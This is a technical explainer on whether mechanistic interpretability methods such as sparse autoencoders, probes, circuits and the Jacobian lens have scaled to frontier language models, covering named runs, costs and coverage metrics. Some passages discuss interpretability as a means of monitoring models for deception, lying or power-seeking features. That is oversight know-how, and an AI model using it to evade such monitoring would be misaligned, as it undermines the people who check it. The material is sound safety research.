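# What would count as interpretability reaching frontier scale

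## Three meanings of scaling interpretability to frontier models

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Developers choose how a large language model learns, but training sets its parameters, billions of numbers that no one can read as they would read a program. On the podcast AXRP (2023), interpretability researcher Neel Nanda compared the task to recovering source code from a compiled program. Researchers who want to explain the network's algorithm, as well as which inputs mattered, call their work mechanistic interpretability.

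Most interpretability work began on small models. People now dispute whether it has "scaled" to frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a stated date. The dispute is hard to follow because "scaled" has at least three meanings. The first, application at size, is that someone has run a method on a model of that size and got recognisable results. The second, coverage, is that the method accounts for most of what such a model computes. The third, use in decisions, is that developers and overseers act differently on safety because of what the method found.

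### What researchers look at inside a model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To do this, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations change with the input, whereas the model's parameters stay fixed once training ends.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that stacks many layers on top of one another. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

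$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the incoming token. $\text{Attn}_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add; these heads mainly move information from one token to another. $\text{MLP}_k$ is what a block of simple units, called neurons, adds after transforming the information at each token separately. Because these terms are summed, a researcher can isolate or alter a single component's contribution and observe the model's output.

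Individual neurons are hard to interpret, even though they are the obvious place to start. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that can't be given a sensible name because it responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space, a particular mixture of many activations, that stands for a concept a person can recognise. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but when $d$ runs into the thousands it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Features that are not quite perpendicular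 affect one another, which Anthropic's *Toy models of superposition* calls "interference". A network can tolerate interference if only a few features are active at a time. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, that neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons, and that some representations do not look like single directions.

If superposition holds, somebody has to unmix the features, and the best-known tool for that is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features out of a very large set:

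$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $x$ holds the activations at one point in the model, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant offset, and $f_i(x)$ says how strongly feature $i$ is active, which for most features on most tokens is zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. After training, people or another language model label each feature by examining the passages that activate it most strongly.

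One such label is "the Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when text mentions the bridge. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

The same bridge can illustrate probing and steering. Probing instead starts with a concept the researcher already has in mind. The researcher collects passages that do and do not mention the bridge, then trains a simple classifier to distinguish them using the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Testing that requires an intervention such as steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, or suppressing it, while the model writes. If the bridge feature does represent the bridge, turning it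 up should make the model's text more about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that their features do shift the model's behaviour in ways that fit their labels.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a circuit might consist of the attention heads and features that lead from "the famous red bridge in San Francisco" to the bridge's name. To find a circuit, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, say one about San Francisco and one about Sydney, and copy a single component's activations from the Sydney run into the San Francisco run. If the answer changes to the Sydney bridge, that component may be part of the circuit.

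### Where the question came from

At the start of 2023 there was little evidence either way on whether such findings would carry over to large models. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked how far lessons from small models should hold at larger sizes, Nanda called it an empirical question without much data. His main example was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head raises the predicted probability of B when A appears again. Researchers had found induction heads in two-layer models and then in every transformer they checked. The largest of these had about 13 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

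Sparse autoencoders were in a weaker position. The best-known result, by Bricken and colleagues in October 2023, came from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They named scaling to frontier models as one of the most important questions ahead and roughly estimated what it would require. A layer with 10,000 neurons and a hundred features per neuron would have a million features. Each feature would need 10,000 weights to detect it and another 10,000 to write it back, so the autoencoder for that single layer would have about 20 billion parameters. Since many features are rare, the autoencoder might also have to see a good part of the original training text. Training it could take more compute than training the model. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the lay account of the same work, was optimistic about scaling and described the next main obstacle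 as "engineering rather than science".

The technical paper was more careful. Under the heading "Scalability of Analysis", it listed a separate problem, which better autoencoder engineering does not solve by itself. Even if autoencoders undid superposition completely, someone would still have to turn millions of small findings into an understanding of the whole model.

Many people doubted the programme, for different reasons. Segerie's essay *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (August 2023) noted that the most prominent circuit analyses covered GPT-2 small and a two-layer model, and were daunting even at that size. In December 2023, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues published a debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. It opened with doubts about how little of a model's performance the explanations captured and whether the results were useful for anything,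 which had little to do with model size. One participant specifically asked for work other than extending "mediocre-quality results" to bigger models. In April 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* called existing techniques "quite primitive and difficult to scale".

In the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, published a month later, Templeton and colleagues recalled the worry that the method might not scale feasibly to state-of-the-art transformers and so would be unable to contribute to safety in practice. Their sentence goes directly from the first meaning of scaling to the third and leaves out how much of the model the features account for, though the paper does list an incomplete set of features among its limitations.

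Reviews from 2026 still list "scale" as an open problem, but they use the word for several different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) raises the concerns that techniques may not transfer from small models, that circuits interact in ways that are hard to untangle, and that the experiments require too much computing. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) lists the number of possible combinations of components, more severe superposition, and outputs that depend on many attention heads. Computing requirements affect whether anyone can run a method at all, while interacting circuits and outputs that depend on many heads mostly affect whether its results would explain much.

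### What each meaning asks for

Someone judging a claim of **application at size** should ask which model the researchers ran the method on and whether the results resemble those on small models. Good evidence is a named model and version, a statement of which parts the researchers examined, and results an outsider can recognise, such as features people can label or a steering effect in the expected direction. This is the easiest of the three tests to check, but the methods require a model's activations, which a company that offers its model only as a service does not provide. Outside researchers therefore tend to work on models whose parameters anyone can download.

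One reason to insist on size is that some behaviour exists only in larger models, so studying small ones cannot explain it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examines how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues chose this task because the 7-billion-parameter version could not do it.

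The same study also illustrates **coverage**. The standard techniques worked on Chinchilla without special adaptation and identified attention heads that attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues proposed that these heads detect, roughly, "the Nth item in a list". This explained the heads' behaviour well on ordinary questions with answers labelled A to D, but only partly when they replaced the labels with random letters. The method therefore worked on a large model, but the explanation was incomplete even for these few heads and did not cover the rest of the network.

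A coverage claim should be judged by how much of the model's computation the explanation accounts for and what it leaves out. Researchers can investigate this by replacing the real activations with the reconstructed ones and measuring how much worse the model predicts. They can also use the explanation to predict behaviour on inputs not used to build it. It also matters what the claim is meant to cover. A list of features describes what information is present at some point in the model, but not how the model gets from one set of features to the next. Circuits are meant to explain that, but Barez and colleagues point out that most circuit methods explain the choice of one token, while the behaviour people worry about unfolds over many.

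The most ambitious reason for wanting high coverage comes from Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he wanted to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". No finite set of tests can establish such a claim, but a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate and check. Olah presented this idea as speculative, with a significant chance of failure. Any unexplained part of the model is a serious problem for such a claim, because that part could produce lies.

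**Use in decisions** requires evidence that a developer or regulator acted on a finding about the model's internals and would not have done the same without it. A developer might delay a release, retrain a model or add a monitor. Evidence of this kind comes more from records of decisions than from experiments, and the first place to look is the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, usually at release. A card that only mentions an interpretability result is not enough, because the evidence must link the finding to the action. It also matters whether a cheaper method would have led to the same action. Barez and colleagues make this one of the main questions of their survey, and they describe the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as "largely untested".

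Usefulness also comes in degrees. Nanda said it would be "reasonably useful, not incredibly useful" for a large team to spend two years searching one system for signs of misalignment. Being able to tell within a day whether a system was deceptive would be more useful.

The three meanings are separate achievements, and coverage is neither necessary nor sufficient for moving from running a method to relying on it. A probe for one property can feed a monitor on a deployed model, and so change what its developer does, while nearly everything else in the model stays unexplained. A complete explanation of a one-layer transformer would be good science, but no release decision depends on it.

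### Why "frontier" needs a date

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet on 4 March 2024, and Templeton and colleagues published their study of it on 21 May, while customers were still using the same version. They called it Anthropic's "medium-sized production model", and Anthropic also sold a larger model at the time. Gemma 2, a family of downloadable models that Google released the same year and that interpretability researchers have used heavily, was small even by 2024 standards. By the end of 2026, neither is close to the frontier. A claim such as "sparse autoencoders work on frontier models" can therefore be defensible when written and misleading two years later, even if the method and evidence haven't changed.

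Parameter counts do not solve this problem. *Not All Attention Is Equal* treats 70 billion parameters and up as the range where the difficulties of scale begin, but Chinchilla reached that size in 2022. In his interview, Nanda warned against judging capability by parameter count, citing Chinchilla, which performed about as well as a Google model several times larger. Companies also keep the counts of many commercial models private, as Anthropic did with Sonnet.

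The date matters most to people who see interpretability as a race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that it might succeed "before models reach an overwhelming level of power". On that view, a method that works on the best model of two years ago may have arrived too late, so anyone claiming success has to give the dates of both the model and the result.

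## Checking whether a method has been run on a frontier-size model

Researchers who say they have run a method on a frontier-size model should report what text they used, what the work cost and who else could repeat it, as well as the model, the parts examined and the two dates. Runs described as "we ran it on a frontier model" can differ greatly on every one of these points.

### Which model, and how good it was on the day

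Templeton and colleagues specify that they used version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, after the fine-tuning that made it an assistant. The model's size is private, and the paper leaves the units off some plots, so a reader has to judge whether it was frontier-size from its capabilities and from the other models Anthropic sold at the time.

A paper's use of the word "frontier" needs the same check. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls Claude 3.5 Haiku "a frontier model", although Anthropic was then offering it as its lightweight model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applies sparse autoencoders to OpenAI's GPT-4, which had by then been out for more than a year.

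A much closer match came in April 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the model as the company's "most capable frontier model to date". *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, describes a sparse autoencoder on one layer of that model, about two-thirds of the way through, with features labelled "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". So Anthropic had the method working on its most capable model by the time it announced it. The work evidently continued, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a section headed "White-box analyses of model internals".

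### How an autoencoder picks its features

Two autoencoders with the same number of features can differ a lot in quality, and much of the difference comes from how they enforce sparsity. The decoder is the sum given earlier, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. The encoder computes the strengths $f_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $w_i$ holds the weights that detect feature $i$, $c_i$ is an offset, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues minimised the average of

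$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i\rVert$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, without changing the reconstruction.

The second term, called an L1 penalty, penalizes the total strength of the active features. Researchers would rather penalize the number of active features, known as L0, but that number changes in jumps, and training by gradients needs something smooth. Using L1 instead makes training settle on strengths that are too low. For a single feature of unit length whose correct strength is $a$, the loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$ rather than at $f = a$.

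Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty for GPT-4 and kept only the $k$ largest values:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}\big(W(x-b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

The matrix $W$ stacks the encoder weights of all the features. With this design, the researcher sets the number of active features directly, and nothing pushes their strengths towards zero. In the paper's comparisons, TopK reconstructed activations better than the L1 design at the same sparsity, and the gap grew with the size of the autoencoder. However, TopK uses a fixed number of active features, so a full stop gets as many as a dense line of code.

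*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a design called JumpReLU, in which each feature has its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Training penalizes this number directly, using an approximate gradient to handle the jumps at the thresholds.

Low reconstruction error does not guarantee good features under any of these designs. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely large autoencoder with $k=1$, which could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by giving each one its own direction, but nobody would learn anything from it.

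The stated size of a dictionary can mislead too, because some features die, meaning they stop activating for any input. Both teams counted a feature as dead if it didn't activate across 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which about 2%, 35% and 65% were dead, respectively. The largest therefore had only about 12 million live features, a little over four times as many as the middle one, despite being eight times its size.

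Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they took no countermeasures. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder's weights as the transpose of the decoder's and added a loss term that trains dead features to model the error left by the live ones. Only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 were dead, which left about 15 million in use. Sonnet's dictionary had fewer features in use, despite having about twice as many in total.

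### One layer or all of them

Both projects looked at a single layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream at the middle of Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there, and because the stream is narrower than the MLP layers, so working with it takes less compute. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to find many features but, they hoped, before the model specialises in predicting the next token.

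The length of the training passages matters as well. The GPT-4 autoencoder was trained on 40 billion tokens, but in passages of only 64 tokens each, so its training data lacked anything GPT-4 represents only after more than a short paragraph of text. This limits its use for studying what a model does late in a long conversation.

Google DeepMind used smaller models but covered many more layers. Its first Gemma Scope, in 2024, covered many layers of the Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In each layer, McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders at three places: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after it. Most have about 16,000 or 256,000 features. At four depths in each model, they also trained a residual-stream autoencoder with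 a million features. They fine-tuned a second version of every autoencoder for the chat model, using answers that Gemma had written.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced this as "full coverage at scale". The phrase means that the tools exist for every layer of every model in the family, not that they account for most of what those models compute. The largest model was also well below frontier size.

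The release also contains tools that span layers, which are harder to engineer. A transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder, uses a few features to predict an MLP block's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder does this for all layers together, so a feature detected in one layer can contribute to every later one. The number of parameters therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. Computation grows the same way in a straightforward implementation, but the team made its growth roughly linear by skipping inactive features. Even so, the largest model with cross-layer transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 has 1 billion parameters. The team writes in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given lower priority to basic research on such tools.

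*Qwen-Scope* (2026) follows the same pattern with TopK autoencoders on all layers of seven Qwen models. The largest are a 27-billion-parameter model with 64 layers and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token. The widest dictionary has about 128,000 features. None of the runs described here covers every layer of a model the size of GPT-4 with millions of features per layer, probably because of the cost.

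### What it costs as models grow

The compute needed to train an autoencoder depends mainly on the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues found that loss fell with compute in roughly a power law, so each doubling of compute cut the loss by about the same proportion. With more compute, it was best to increase both the features and the steps, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. A team can use such a curve to choose the settings for a large run from a series of small ones.

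Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for GPT-4 that relates error to the number of features $n$ and the number active at once, $k$. With $k=32$ it reduces to approximately

$$L(n) \approx 1.5\,n^{-0.16} + 0.20$$

where an error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activation. Doubling the number of features removes about 11% of the first term. The second term stays however large $n$ becomes. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and suggest that the activations may contain noise, or some structure that this kind of autoencoder does not capture.

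Larger dictionaries also need more text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training a dictionary with $n$ features grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. Sixteen times as many features would then need about six times as many tokens and nearly a hundred times as much compute.

The finding most relevant to frontier models is that, within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error when $k$ was held constant. The exponent was also worse for larger models, so a given increase in features reduced the error by less. An autoencoder large enough for one generation of models will therefore be too small for a larger generation.

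A modest run still takes a manageable amount of compute and storage. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, describes in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* how it trained an autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a downloadable model with about a trillion parameters. The training required activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, collecting them would take about a year. The engineers modified software designed for serving models to many users and reached 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines can collect the activations in six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours, and the compressed activations fill about 33 terabytes.

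Bricken and colleagues worried in 2023 that an autoencoder might take more compute to train than the model. A few hundred GPU-hours is far less than it takes to train the model, but that figure excludes training the autoencoder. It also covers only one layer and less than a tenth of the tokens that Gao and colleagues used.

### Reading words instead of learned features

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, needs far less data because it has no dictionary to learn. It uses the model's own vocabulary. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, the lens finds, for each token and each layer, the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either now or later in the text:

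$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ alters the final layer at token $t'$, which is either $t$ or a later token. Averaging over positions and over 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to any one context. $W_U$ is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token, so applying it here gives a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly, which works in late layers but much less well in early ones.

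*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, gives an example in which Claude has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a larger test, they asked the model to think of an item from a category such as sports and then name it. Swapping in the direction for a different item brought that item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

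These are recognisable results from many layers of large commercial models. Most are on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and some analyses of Opus 4.6. None of these was Anthropic's newest model when the paper came out, since Anthropic (2026) had published its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 four weeks earlier.

The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A concept that takes two tokens to write has no direction of its own, so what the lens can show depends on the model's vocabulary. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that on a Qwen model, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases, the lens turned up single tokens meaning "what does it mean" where a sentence was ambiguous.

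That review is also the best outside evidence that the method works. Anthropic invited it and supplied an advance draft, but the reviewer and two collaborators did their own computing and reproduced experiments from the paper on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts instead of 1,000. They also tried the lens on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, with four prompts and about an hour on eight GPUs. It "seemed to do reasonably", though they had not checked it very hard. However, judging by its title, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a small model from 2019.

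Such read-out methods are developing quickly. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a variant called the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. They present the results as preliminary. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own activations into sentences, a method it calls natural language autoencoders.

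### Who can repeat the run

Outsiders can check some of these runs from start to finish and others only by looking at examples.

| Run | Can outsiders download the model? | What else they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues | No | Example passages for individual features |
| GPT-4, Gao and colleagues | No | A feature viewer, the training code, and autoencoders for the much smaller GPT-2 |
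| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic | No | Code for the Jacobian lens and a demonstration on open models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire | Yes | An account of the engineering, with examples of features and steering |
| Gemma 3 up to 27 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues | Yes | All the autoencoders and transcoders |

An outsider can use the feature viewer for GPT-4 to judge whether a label fits the passages. Measuring the reconstruction error or steering the model would require GPT-4's activations, which only OpenAI has. Anyone with suitable hardware can do both with Gemma 3. The Jacobian lens falls between these two cases, because outsiders can test it on other models but cannot confirm what Anthropic found in Claude.

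A downloadable model can still be hard to run. Goodfire publicly released two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, alongside *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025). Because most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, the company also uploaded databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Downloadable models are also getting larger. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that the Chinese company Moonshot planned to release the parameters of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, by 27 July 2026. According to the review of the Jacobian lens, the main difficulty with models too big for one machine is likely to be computing gradients at all.

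### What a successful run establishes

The runs on GPT-4, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Mythos Preview make it very unlikely that something about large models stops autoencoders from finding recognisable features. But familiar techniques needed adjusting. Goodfire found that steering R1 from the first token of its reasoning failed, and worked only after the model had written its usual opening, something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". When Goodfire steered some features too strongly, R1 returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent, which the company had not seen in models without such reasoning.

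Recognisable features are also weaker evidence than they look. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Someone who sees only those passages could label it "stop", and the label would score well on a common automated test even though the feature is inactive for most uses of the word. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

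Even a correct label doesn't show how the model uses the concept. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and power-seeking in Sonnet, but cautioned that a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. A successful run also doesn't mean that the method captures much of the model. The Jacobian lens produces readable words on Sonnet 4.5, but the part of the activations it describes never accounts for more than a tenth of their variance.

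## Measuring how much of a model's internal activity is accounted for

Researchers use four common measures of how much of a model's activations a method captures, and the same autoencoder can score very differently on them. Gao and colleagues report two very different but consistent results for OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder. It scores 98.2% on one measure, while on another, replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction makes GPT-4 perform only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

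### Variance explained

The simplest measure compares the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with a very crude guess, which is to predict the average activation vector $\bar{x}$ every time:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does no better than always predicting the average activation scores 0%. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65% for each of their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. A GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million features with 32 active at once would score about 70% under the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted.

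Up to a third of the variance in one layer of Sonnet was therefore unaccounted for. That loss could be serious or trivial, because squared error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the model uses it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction that had the highest variance at its site in the model but no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 features to represent this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

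Small parts of the activations can also strongly affect a model's answers. In one of Anthropic's experiments with the Jacobian lens, researchers split the vector for a concept into a part that 16 lens directions could describe and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the matching part of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

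Researchers can test whether an autoencoder that reconstructs well has also found the right features by training it on artificial activations built from known directions. Shi and colleagues recount a test in which researchers mixed 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 features on the result. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, close to the Sonnet figure, but their features closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK autoencoders recovered nearly all of the directions in the same setting. A score of 67% alone therefore doesn't show whether an autoencoder has found the right features.

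### Loss recovered

A measure based on the model's predictions avoids some of these problems. A language model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over many tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers run the model three times on the same text: once untouched, once with the activations at one layer deleted (set to zero), and once with the autoencoder's reconstruction in their place. Then they compute

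$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

In a hypothetical example, the model's original loss is 2.0. The loss rises to 10.0 when the activations are deleted, but only to 2.144 when they are replaced with the reconstruction. The share of the loss recovered is $(10.0-2.144)/(10.0-2.0)$, or 98.2%.

The score is high mostly because deleting the residual stream raises the loss to 10.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%, and at 2.144 about 11.7%. At 10.0, the probability is about one in 22,000, not much better than drawing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. The loss rises this much because the deletion erases everything the earlier layers have computed, and the later layers have no other input. Almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.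 Gao and colleagues warn that even a very poor explanation of the model's behaviour can score highly, and they give their own 98.2% only in a footnote, "for completeness".

The choice of baseline also makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Some researchers replace the activations with their average instead of with zero, which raises the loss less. If using the average gave a loss of 5.0 in the invented example, the same reconstruction would recover $(5.0-2.144)/(5.0-2.0)$, or 95.2%.

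### Compute-equivalent loss

Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much training compute would produce an ordinary model with the same loss as the one running on the reconstruction. Answering this requires a scaling law, a curve that relates loss to training compute. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + R\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where $C_0$ is the compute that went into the original model. $E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and $R$ is the original model's reducible loss, the part that more compute would lower.

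To continue the invented example, let $R$ be 1.2, which makes $E$ 0.8, and let $\alpha$ be 0.05. With the reconstruction in place, the reducible part is $2.144 - 0.8 = 1.344$, or 12% more than before. The matching compute is

$$\frac{C}{C_0} = 1.12^{-1/0.05} = 1.12^{-20} \approx 0.10$$

The rise of 0.144, though small next to a loss of 10, is equivalent to throwing away nine-tenths of the training compute. With these numbers, a developer needs ten times as much compute to lower the reducible loss by 11%.

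| What the rise from 2.0 to 2.144 is compared with (invented numbers) | Result |
|---|---|
| The damage from setting the activations to zero | 98.2% of loss recovered |
| The damage from replacing them with their average | 95.2% of loss recovered |
| The gain from more training compute | A model worth about 10% of the original compute |

OpenAI also gave the compute figure to the public in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, which describes the result as equivalent to a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute".

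This is the more informative of the two numbers, but it only measures how well GPT-4 predicts text after researchers replaced a single layer. It doesn't mean that the autoencoder accounts for 10% of GPT-4, and replacing more layers would presumably add more error. The result also depends heavily on the scaling law. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 in the invented example, the same rise in loss would correspond to 32% of the original compute. To check such a figure, an outsider needs the developer's scaling law as well as the model, and developers often keep both private.

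Both loss-based measures have another weakness that matters for safety. They average over ordinary text, so rare behaviour hardly affects them. Suppose the model does something unusual on one token in a million and the autoencoder misses it completely, so the reconstruction adds 10 to the loss on that token. The average loss rises by only 0.00001.

A low loss also doesn't show that anyone understands the features that produce it. Gao and colleagues tried to measure this understanding on the small model GPT-2. They described each feature by simple patterns of tokens, used the descriptions to predict how strongly the feature would be active, and ran the model on activations rebuilt from those predictions. This worked better than explaining only pairs of adjacent tokens, which is a low bar. The test is still a good one, because features that nobody can describe don't improve the result. They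 did not report a result for GPT-4.

### The share of known concepts that have a feature

Researchers can also list concepts the model evidently has and count how many have a feature, instead of measuring error. Templeton and colleagues did this for Sonnet. They gave it a phrase naming each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

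Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary, which had 34 million features.

A reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The borough test therefore measures how many concepts have their own labelled feature, which is useful to someone who plans to search the dictionary for a particular concept.

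The test also depends on which tasks it includes. Gao and colleagues used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and checked how well the best single feature did on each. GPT-4's autoencoders improved on these tasks during training, although they weren't trained for them. But Gao and colleagues call the measure noisy and dependent on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

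Board games offer a more complete list, because the rules determine which facts describe a position. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a small transformer that had learned to predict chess moves. Researchers tested whether a single autoencoder feature could identify each property of the board, such as which piece stands on a given square. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 out of 1, while simple probes on the same activations scored 0.98. The model had represented nearly everything on the list, but the autoencoders had single features for only about half of it. The autoencoders scored 0.85 when the researchers could combine several features to rebuild the board.

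### How rare a concept a dictionary can hold

Which boroughs or chemical elements get a feature is not random. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 single-word names from each of four categories (elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. Common names nearly always had a feature and rare ones seldom did. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature was slightly below one divided by the number of live features:

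$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

The rule held for all three dictionaries, and the threshold was similar in all four categories.

The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so a concept had to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of getting a feature. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 83 times rarer, and the dictionary would need about a billion live features to give it the same chance.

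The compute required rises faster than the number of features, because the autoencoder also needs more training text. If each feature needs a fixed number of examples, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, 83 times as many features require 83 times as many tokens and almost 7,000 times as much compute. With the slower growth in tokens that Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-4, the run would need about 1,500 times as much compute. They note, however, that this trend must eventually break, since each feature would be trained on fewer and fewer examples.

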